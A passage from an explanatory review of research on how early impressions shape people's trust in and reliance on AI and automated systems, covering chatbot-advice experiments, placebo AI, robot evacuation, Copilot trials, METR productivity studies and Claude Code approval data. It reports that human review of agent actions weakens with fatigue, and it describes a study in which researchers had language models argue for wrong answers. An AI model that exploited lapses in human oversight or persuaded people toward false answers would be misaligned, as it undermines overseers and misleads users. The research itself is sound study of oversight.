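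Gao and Lee simulated a system that developed faults and then recovered, after which it outperformed manual control. Simulated operators who could see it working soon went back to it, while those who couldn't were more likely to stay with manual control. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain why some experiments conflict. Trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's study, where people had to use an automatic pump to see how well it worked, but in other studies people returned to recovered automation without delay. The studies also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

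### Evidence for selective sampling

Denrell reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect in individual choices, and says that researchers have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. In an experiment described in *The road not taken*, researchers manipulated the initial evidence, then had people choose repeatedly between two identical options. The experiment builds on 2020 work by Harris and colleagues, which indicated that consistently choosing whatever seems best can preserve inaccurate beliefs under some conditions.

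The evidence from automation is less direct. Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people trusted and used a system less if it had started out unreliable, even after it improved. They suggest that people don't use a system they distrust, and so come to trust it even less. They also argue that this loop could turn a small initial difference between two people into a large one. If Elena is just willing enough to switch the program on and her colleague is just too wary, Elena's trust can grow as she sees correct labels that her colleague doesn't see.

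Selective sampling can't explain why the insect experts stayed distrustful, because they saw all 40 labels whatever they thought of them. Most order experiments also show everyone the same outputs. Tolmeijer and colleagues' home search is a partial exception, because participants could leave the system's suggestion unopened. In ordinary use, people can stop using a system they distrust, so a bad start may do more lasting damage than these experiments suggest.

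How much a bad start matters probably depends on whether people are free to stop using the system. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell applies the same idea to impressions of other people and argues that negative first impressions are more stable than positive ones because they make further contact less likely. Negative impressions are more likely to change when people meet often anyway. If Elena's clinic requires her to run every mole through the program, she will keep seeing its labels whether or not she likes it, and a bad start should matter less.

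Staying with a system that starts badly is risky because some systems that look bad are bad. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning makes people less likely to reject good options too early, but more likely to persist with poor ones.

An experiment could separate selective sampling from the other explanations. Participants would use a system that performs badly at first, and they could switch it off. A random half of those who did would continue to see its outputs. If mainly the people who still saw the outputs went back to the system once it improved, the others probably stayed away because they hadn't seen the improvement. If neither group went back, anchoring or biased reading would be a better explanation.

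## When do people keep relying on a system that performs badly?

Undue trust should be easier to correct than the undue distrust that selective sampling preserves, but only if people recognise a system's errors, and often they can't. Elena learns from a laboratory whether her program was right. Researchers call such information, received after a decision, outcome feedback. Many people who ask a chatbot for advice never get this feedback.

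### Chatbots that were never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

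The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often people adopted its answer instead:

| Experiment | Feedback | Right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
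|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The percentages are lower in Experiment 3 because the last question was harder to argue about. It was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one of those students felt least sure about.

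In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and came to discount bad advice. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, participants got no feedback, and their reliance showed no systematic change. An assistant that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

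In Experiment 3, the never-right assistant even persuaded more students than the always-right one when there was no feedback (48% compared with 38%), though that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Both assistants were arguing for a false answer when these rates were measured, so "always right" describes only the first four conversations.

Feedback didn't stop everyone from relying on a bad assistant. An ideal learner who starts with no view should expect an assistant that has just been wrong four times to be right about 17% of the time. If a question has only two answers, the assistant's choice is a good reason to choose the other one. Yet 61% of people in Experiment 1 still adopted its answer, compared with about 40% if they had changed their minds at random about such uncertain answers.

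Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 90% after four correct answers. The rise was not significant, but there was little room for a larger one, and Experiment 3 suggests that a good record can add some trust. In that experiment, an assistant that had always been right gave a wrong answer to students who had started with the correct one. It persuaded 67% of those who had seen its record confirmed and only 38% of those who hadn't, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback made people less likely to be misled by the bad assistant, but more likely to be misled by the good one when it was wrong.

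### Rejecting a claim without doubting its source

The students who received no feedback didn't accept everything the assistants said. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right assistant persuaded 83% of the students it disagreed with, while the never-right one persuaded 53%. At the end, students also rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often. But in the last conversation, they followed both assistants equally.

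Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If Elena's program labels an obviously harmless mole malignant, she may overrule it, blame an odd photograph and trust the next label as much as before.

People noticed false claims mainly when they were already confident in their own answer. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the truth of the assistant's claim was unrelated to its track record. True claims were hardly more persuasive than false ones among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 percentage points more persuasive at 90% confidence. This is a problem because people tend to ask for advice when they aren't confident.

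The design also removed a clue that people often have, which is how often an assistant agrees with their own answers. Each participant's first four questions included two they had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, so the always-right and never-right assistants each agreed with them exactly twice. Elena could use this clue to tell an always-right program from an always-wrong one without lab results. If she can classify 80% of moles correctly on her own, the always-right program will agree with her on 80% of them, and the always-wrong one on only 20%.

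Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), both cited by Jones and colleagues, found that people could learn an adviser's quality without explicit feedback. Those advisers gave estimates or simple choices instead of arguing in conversation. The complete lack of learning in Experiment 2, where participants got 49% of the 30 questions right, may therefore apply mainly to questions on which people do no better than chance.

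### Trust in AI or good arguments?

High reliance in a first conversation could come from a belief that AI knows best or from good arguments. Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer without any reasons. In the first round of the groups with feedback, before any had arrived, about 30% of the students contradicted by a hint switched to the assistant's answer, compared with 61% to 74% of those contradicted in a conversation. A general belief in AI can therefore explain only part of the early reliance.

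Experiment 4 replaced the AI with another participant for some people, without telling anyone which kind of adviser they had. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI, so its reputation may have helped. But about half the people with a human adviser wrongly thought their adviser was an AI, and that belief made no detectable difference to how often they changed their answers. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

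An assistant that gives a new explanation with each answer may not need to make a lasting good impression for people to rely on it. They can remember that it was wrong earlier and still find its latest explanation convincing. In Experiment 1, participants rated the reliability of the assistant that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 on average, even though most of them had just taken its advice.

Participants who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in the subject were not. Few participants claimed advanced knowledge, so this is weak evidence about specialists.

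Other features of the study also limit how directly the percentages apply to everyday use. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The assistants were also set up to defend the answers they had been given, and a chatbot that makes a mistake by accident may be less convincing.

### Mistakes after a good start

Seeing a system perform well at first can lead people to make mistakes even when they are free to check its work. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports the earlier version of the kitchen experiment on AI sceptics and optimists. The 110 students in this version used an AI search tool to check 30 cooking videos against rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. About half began with the rules that the tool handled well.

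Students who began with the tool's strengths reached more wrong conclusions about the rules, and the order explained about 6% of the variation in errors. They also judged the tool's strengths better. Students who began with its weaknesses underestimated how accurately it detected the things it was good at and felt less sure of their estimates. The order made no detectable difference to how well students judged the tool's weaknesses.

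About half the students also saw explanations, such as which parts of a video the tool had used and how confident it was. The explanations didn't significantly reduce mistakes or remove the effect of the order. When students predicted whether the tool would match new images to a search, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

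Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good start caused over-reliance. They inferred this from the extra mistakes and from students' own reports of how much they used the explanations. They didn't measure over-reliance directly, for instance by counting how often students accepted a wrong search result.

Tiredness could also have contributed. Students worked through the list from the top, so those who began with the tool's strengths reached its weaknesses towards the end of the roughly 20-minute task, when they may have been less willing to watch a video closely. Having everyone finish with the same new set of difficult rules would help to separate the effects of tiredness from those of trust.

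Authority and urgency are less plausible explanations here. The students were not in an emergency, the tool gave them no orders, and they could watch the videos themselves. However, the alternative to relying on the tool was watching 30 videos, which takes much longer than reading a list of search results.

### An AI that does nothing

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested whether people stay optimistic about an AI that doesn't exist in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. A placebo is a medical treatment with no active ingredient, which can make patients feel better because they expect it to work. The researchers looked for a similar effect with word puzzles. They told participants that an AI would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of the puzzles to their stress, but there was no AI and nothing adjusted the difficulty.

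In the second of two experiments, 75 people tried 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with its help and 21.1 alone, but they solved about 61%, or roughly 24 puzzles, either way. Their forecast for the AI was about right, but they underestimated how many they would solve alone.

After the task, people rated their performance about 1.3 points lower on a seven-point scale than they had predicted. But the ratings fell by a similar amount with and without the supposed AI, so people still believed it had helped.

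The first experiment, with 255 people, included a claim that was easier to check. One group read that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They could have noticed that this wasn't happening, but they still agreed more strongly than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well (4.3 versus 3.5 out of 7).

Kosch and colleagues suggest that people gave more weight to events that fitted the description, such as an easy puzzle that happened to follow a mistake. If so, an early belief changed how people read later evidence, but the experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

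In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to create low expectations instead. They told about half of 64 participants that an AI had improved people's performance and reduced their stress. The rest read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and increased stress. Everyone then identified letters that flashed on a screen. The AI was supposedly on for half the trials, but it did not exist.

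Participants thought the AI improved their scores, whichever description they had read. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off. They did perform very slightly better when they thought it was on, with 90.1% correct against 89.4%, and were about 7 milliseconds faster. The two descriptions produced no clear difference in expectations, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

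Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 90 new people online. Just over half of them had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. This group still expected to perform better and faster with the AI, but no longer expected to get more answers right. Some of the optimism in the first experiment may therefore have come from people who hadn't taken in the warning.

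These studies isolate people's beliefs quite well, because the AI had no real abilities, it gave no instructions, and nobody faced danger. But participants never had to decide whether to follow it, so the results concern expectations rather than reliance. It is also harder to notice that a system does nothing than that it gives wrong answers.

Feedback on a person's own results may not be enough to correct undue trust, because the feedback has to show what the system contributed. People could often tell whether they had solved a puzzle, but they couldn't see how they would have done on it without the supposed AI. Software developers who misjudged how much AI tools affected their productivity had much the same problem.

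### Following a robot that has just failed

People sometimes follow a system even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided people through a building before the researchers staged a fire. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot in the emergency, although half had watched it perform poorly as a guide a few minutes earlier.

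Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The robot led each volunteer to a conference room, sometimes after going into the wrong room and travelling in a circle twice. While the volunteer sat inside with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had used to enter.

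The researchers also tested other failures. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Of the 42 volunteers in total, 37 followed the robot's directions in the emergency, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit, according to figures Robinette gave R&D World. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

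This result is odd if first impressions last, because half the people in the main experiment had a bad first experience of the robot and it made no visible difference to what they did. If an early belief did last, it probably came from the robot's label, its appearance or a general faith in machines. The group with the bad first experience had only 13 people, so the result doesn't rule out that some people would refuse to follow such a robot. If one person in ten would refuse, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about a quarter of the time.

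The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. Volunteers may have realised that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness or thought that the experiment required it. Every volunteer faced the same alarm in the same university study, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The volunteers did have another way out, so they can't have followed the robot because they had no alternative.

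Some of the same researchers got a very different result with a virtual maze. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to find their way out of two mazes, choosing before each one whether to use a robot guide. The share of people who said they trusted the robot dropped by 53% when it had performed poorly. These answers closely matched people's decisions about whether to use it again.

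The maze also put people under time pressure, with either a bonus for a quick exit or a simulated threat to their survival. Time pressure alone therefore doesn't guarantee that people will follow a robot that has already failed. But a threat on a screen is much milder than smoke in a hallway. The maze players also had to choose to use the robot, whereas the volunteers in the building opened a door and found the robot already pointing the way.

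The failures may also have meant different things to people. The maze robot failed at the same job it would do next, while the building robot failed on a calm walk to a meeting room, and people may have assumed that an emergency robot would do better in an emergency. Researchers could test this by having a robot fail in a practice evacuation and comparing it with a plain arrow on the wall that had also been wrong. If people followed the arrow just as readily, faith in robots would be a poor explanation for why they followed the robot.

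### Complacency after long success

A person can also come to rely on a system too much after long experience with it. Complacency is a failure to check a system enough, often because it has worked well so far. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) measured complacency in 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at.

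People generally checked too little, but those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who hadn't. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Some people who checked very little still avoided the mistake, so complacency made an error more likely but not certain.

It isn't hard to see why a single failure could change someone's habits. Suppose that checking one of the program's labels takes Elena a minute, and that an error she misses costs her an hour. After 100 correct labels in a row, an ideal learner would put the chance of an error on the next mole at about 1%. The expected cost of not checking is then about 0.6 minutes, so checking isn't worth the time. If one of the 100 labels had been wrong, the chance would be about 2% and the expected cost 1.2 minutes, and she should check. (In medicine,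 a missed error could of course cost far more than an hour.)

Complacency therefore differs from an ordinary first impression, which rests on very little evidence. Elena's confidence after 100 correct labels is well founded as long as the program stays the same. If an update makes it worse, she may not notice, because she has stopped doing the checks that would reveal the change. Laboratory results for every mole would expose new errors even if she wasn't looking for them.

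### When people do notice

People can often recognise a bad system without outcome feedback if they can judge its outputs themselves. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared people's trust in classifiers of different accuracy, with and without explanations. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and even faithful explanations of a bad classifier didn't persuade people to trust it. The classifiers' task was to detect offensive Twitter posts, which most people can recognise themselves. By contrast, the novices who trusted a 47.5% accurate insect classifier mostly couldn't tell one species from another.

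Visible errors also reduce what people will pay to use a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants saw each result, then a summary of how often the tool had erred. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each correct diagram.

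The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If only the tool's success rate mattered, someone who expected it to work 90% of the time should bid up to 45 cents, and someone who expected 50% should bid up to 25. Bids fell as the tool's record worsened, but by about 6 cents rather than the 20 this simple calculation predicts.

The average bid was below the break-even value in every group, so this weak response isn't clear evidence that participants were too optimistic. They had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. They may also have disliked the risk of paying for nothing.

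Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams, being more surprising, to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids in the two cases were 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference. The number of errors people saw mattered more, and the summary screen made those errors very hard to miss.

Elena would stay optimistic about a bad program only if its errors were hidden from her or seemed irrelevant. She might be unable to judge the moles herself and never see the laboratory results. She might learn how her patients fared but not how they would have fared without the program. Or she might see the program fail and attribute the failure to circumstances that no longer apply. A persuasive chatbot could keep her relying on it even if she knew its poor record.

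Incomplete feedback can also mislead Elena. Suppose the laboratory tests only the moles that the program labels malignant. Out of 100 moles, ten are malignant, and the program correctly labels five of them and raises no false alarms. The laboratory will confirm all five labels, so the program will look perfect to Elena even though it missed half the cancers.

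## Do first impressions last outside the laboratory?

Most trust experiments take place in a single sitting, so they can show that an early belief lasts through the next 40 cases but not through the next month. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) makes the same complaint about research on AI-assisted decisions in general. Longer studies exist, but researchers have less control over them. Over several months, people stop answering surveys, companies update their software and employers change the rules about using it.

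### Six weeks with cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested how the first description of such a system affects drivers over time. They gave each of three matched groups of 17 people a different description. Everyone then used the same system to drive the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

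| Description | Beliefs about what the system could do | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The standard for comparison | Rose steadily |
| Left out the system's problems | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Warned of problems that never occurred | Moved towards the correct group's | Started lower, then rose steadily |

Experience corrected both misinformed groups' beliefs about the system's abilities. It also raised the trust of drivers who had received too many warnings, but it did not restore the trust of those who had read the flattering description, even though all three groups used the same system.

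The praise in the description therefore raised trust only briefly, and its lasting effect was to lower it. Drivers who read it lost trust over problems that did not bother the correctly informed drivers. Similarly, the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study kept their trust in an aid if they knew why it might err. It is less clear why trust kept falling after drivers had discovered the problems. Perhaps people who have found one undisclosed fault expect to find more. Three drives are too few to rule out a later recovery in trust.

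Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, adds a measure of behaviour. Drivers had a visual side task, and Beggiato recorded how often they completed it, assuming that alert drivers would set it aside when they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers set it aside before situations that the system might not handle. Drivers who had read nothing about these situations did so only after encountering one. Those who had read about imaginary problems were already losing their extra caution by the second drive.

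That fading was harmless in the simulator, because the problems didn't exist, but it could be dangerous on a real road. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. According to the thesis, trust rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. But drivers tended to forget the limitations they hadn't run into, which were real this time, so their understanding of the system became less accurate while their trust stayed high.

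Each of those drives took about 40 minutes. An experiment lasting under an hour would have ended soon after the first drive, while trust was still rising.

### Nine days of forecasts and a broken algorithm

*Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* (2024) reports two studies that followed a total of 427 people for nine days in their ordinary surroundings. Participants forecast exchange rates or maximum temperatures with the help of advice, some of it from an inaccurate algorithm. Engineers used this algorithm significantly less as the days went by. The change over time depended on both the source of the advice and whether the participant was an engineer.

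Using an inaccurate algorithm less is good calibration, not the algorithm aversion that the title suggests. If the engineers had a favourable view of the algorithm on the first day, they didn't keep it. It is less clear why the other participants behaved differently. They may have been slower to notice the errors, or used the algorithm less from the start and so had less room to cut back.

A field experiment in the logistics industry found that distrust of an algorithm can outlast the malfunction that caused it (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*). When the algorithm temporarily stopped working properly, workers relied on it less, and the joint performance of workers and algorithm got worse. These effects did not completely disappear after the algorithm was working normally again. In Kahr and colleagues' laboratory study of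 legal cases, by contrast, reliance recovered within the 14 cases.

The drop in reliance may have been partly beneficial. Du and colleagues found that the malfunction could lead people who had relied heavily on the algorithm to overcome their over-reliance and put more effort into evaluating and improving its recommendations. The workers already had an established level of reliance when the algorithm failed, so the experiment does not show that a bad first impression has a lasting effect, only that a later failure can.

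Kahr and colleagues also ran a field study with logistics professionals, which *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* summarises. They came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections, and their trust seemed to depend partly on how consistent the system was. This fits the cruise control results. People may get used to a fault they know about but react much more strongly when a system suddenly behaves differently.

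### Office workers and Copilot

The Australian government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Teams, is one of the largest workplace studies to ask people's views before and after they used the tool. The Digital Transformation Agency, which evaluated the trial, counted about 5,760 licences across 56 government agencies.

People were still generally optimistic about Copilot after the trial, but they had become less positive about most of the activities they had expected it to help with. In Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes*, 77% of the 330 people who completed both surveys were optimistic about Copilot, slightly more than before they had used it. Belief that it would reduce time spent on emails fell by 32%, and belief that it would mean fewer meetings fell by 54%. The only rise, a small one, was in the share who thought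 it improved the quality of their work.

A vague belief is harder to refute than a precise one. People can count their meetings, but no single event would prove them wrong to feel optimistic about Copilot. Their optimism may also have been justified, since Copilot was useful for other things, and more than 70% of people in the final survey had used it to summarise meetings.

The people who answered both surveys may also have been unusually keen. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports 1,556 responses before use and 831 afterwards, and nearly four in five of those who answered the first survey are missing from the comparison. If disappointed users were less likely to fill in the second, the average would have held up even if many people had changed their minds.

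Some people who used Copilot only a few times a month told the agency that they had stopped because of a poor first experience. Others said they had stopped because checking and editing its output took longer than doing the work themselves. The first group's accounts are the most direct sign in the trial that a bad start can last. Selective sampling would produce this pattern, since people who give up on a tool don't see it do better. But the agency doesn't say how many of these users there were, and someone who has abandoned a tool may remember their first experience as worse than it was.

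The Australian Treasury (2025) surveyed its staff before and after a 14-week trial of Copilot in 2024 and found that their high expectations did not last. According to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*, 75% expected Copilot to be useful for some of their tasks, and only 6% expected it to be of little or no use. Afterwards, 59% said it had been of little or no use. IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* adds that only about a quarter of the 218 participants were using it frequently by the end, and quotes the evaluation's explanation that unmet expectations reduced use.

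The two evaluations of Copilot measured different things, so their seemingly conflicting results can both be true. Someone can find little use for Copilot in their current job and still be optimistic about it.

Without a survey before use, researchers cannot tell whether a favourable opinion came from the software or from the people who chose to try it. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports that Copilot users at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions rated their job satisfaction an estimated 0.56 points higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. But the department did not assign licences at random and had no data from before the trial. If keener staff were more likely to get a licence, some of their enthusiasm may have predated the trial.

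### Programmers after an hour, and after ten days

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students three times about GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code. The students answered before a lecture on the tool, after the lecture, and after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large existing program. The instructor deliberately showed the class some of Copilot's mistakes as well as its successes.

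After the lecture, 35 students said their trust had risen. The published percentages imply the following changes during the project:

| Trust after the lecture | Rose further during the project | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose (35 students) | 17 | 4 | 14 |
| Stayed the same or fell (36 students) | 11 | 13 | 12 |

So 21 of the 35 students kept or added to their early gain in trust, while 14 lost at least some of it. An early gain was a poor predictor of how trust changed later. Students whose trust in Copilot rose during the lecture were more likely than the others to trust it more after the project, but also slightly more likely to trust it less.

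The students' explanations suggest that their trust changed in response to what Copilot did. Correct code was the most common reason they gave for a rise in trust during the project. Among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and the same share said Copilot needed a competent programmer to do part of the work. One student described having to find the right file by hand after Copilot had repeatedly failed to locate it. A lecture with a small exercise would give students few chances to discover such weaknesses.

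### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known evidence that people can misjudge an AI tool after using it for real work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

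Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut task time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The slowdown would have been hard for the developers to notice, even though they recorded their own working times. Each of them did about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours. With so few tasks, the ordinary variation between them could easily hide a 19% difference, and nobody could do the same task both with and without AI to compare.

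The developers' optimism was also not strictly a first impression of the tools. Almost all of them had already used language models, typically for tens to hundreds of hours, although only 44% had used Cursor. Experts in economics and machine learning who did not take part were even more optimistic, predicting that AI would reduce working time by 39% and 38% respectively. The developers probably shared a widespread belief about AI, and a few weeks of work did little to change it.

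This result came from tools that are now outdated. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

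The real savings were probably larger, because the developers with the highest expectations were the hardest to study. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the gain, but thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

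A developer who believed in early 2025 that AI saved 20% of their time, and never reconsidered, would have been wrong at first but might have become right later.

People now report much larger gains, but METR is still cautious about their size. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers reported a median speed-up of three times, but estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven staff members' AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

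By November 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic who used its most capable internal model were reporting that they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR still concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The staff were right that AI was helping a great deal, but their estimate of how much could still be far off.

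### What experienced users of coding agents do

Usage records avoid the problems of self-report. A coding agent is a program that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, and Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each action by default. Users could also let it act without asking, or interrupt it while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared people with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, but by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

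Anthropic suggests that trust builds gradually and that people change how they supervise the agent. On this account, new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible response to a tool that usually works. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. New users interrupt less often, but that doesn't mean they supervise less, because someone who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting.

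*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real conversations with coding agents, also found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. They more often corrected it after it had finished.

Automatic approval could also rise because people who use it may be more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If all 20 are still using it after 750 sessions, but only 30 of the 80 are, automatic approval will have risen from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic's figures, published in February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day and is unlikely to be a typical user.

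Users who have a bad start may be especially likely to disappear from the data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, people who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19% as failures without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These people may have kept using the tool, however, and a novice at one task may already have used the agent for months. To find out whether the effects of a bad start last, a researcher would have to follow everyone who began in the same week with the same version, including those who left, and compare people whose first sessions happened to go well with those whose first sessions happened to go badly.

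The agent also got better while people were using it. Among Anthropic's employees, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of all sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Someone who gives a tool more freedom after it improves is learning from new evidence rather than holding to a first impression. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable. The study links this to their growing experience, but the AI tools may also have improved between the waves.

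People may also keep approving actions out of habit, without forming any opinion of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is not in itself a mistake. But in a test, 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Such a large drop within one session looks more like fatigue or routine than a considered rise in trust. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

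That change makes later usage records harder to interpret. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. One customer, Garner Health, made it the default for all 550 of its employees. Users who keep the default may trust the agent, or they may never have thought about the setting.

Distrust can also go unnoticed when an employer requires people to use a system. If Elena's clinic requires her to run every mole through the program, the records will show the same steady use whether she admires it or ignores every label. The only sign of her reliance would be how often she changes her diagnosis to match the program's, which a count of sessions doesn't measure.

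## Can trust be restored after an early failure?

People who abandon a tool after a bad first session, as some of Copilot's users did, may never find out that it has improved. Attempts to win them back count as trust repair, whether the tool's makers fix it, tell users something about the failure, or do both.

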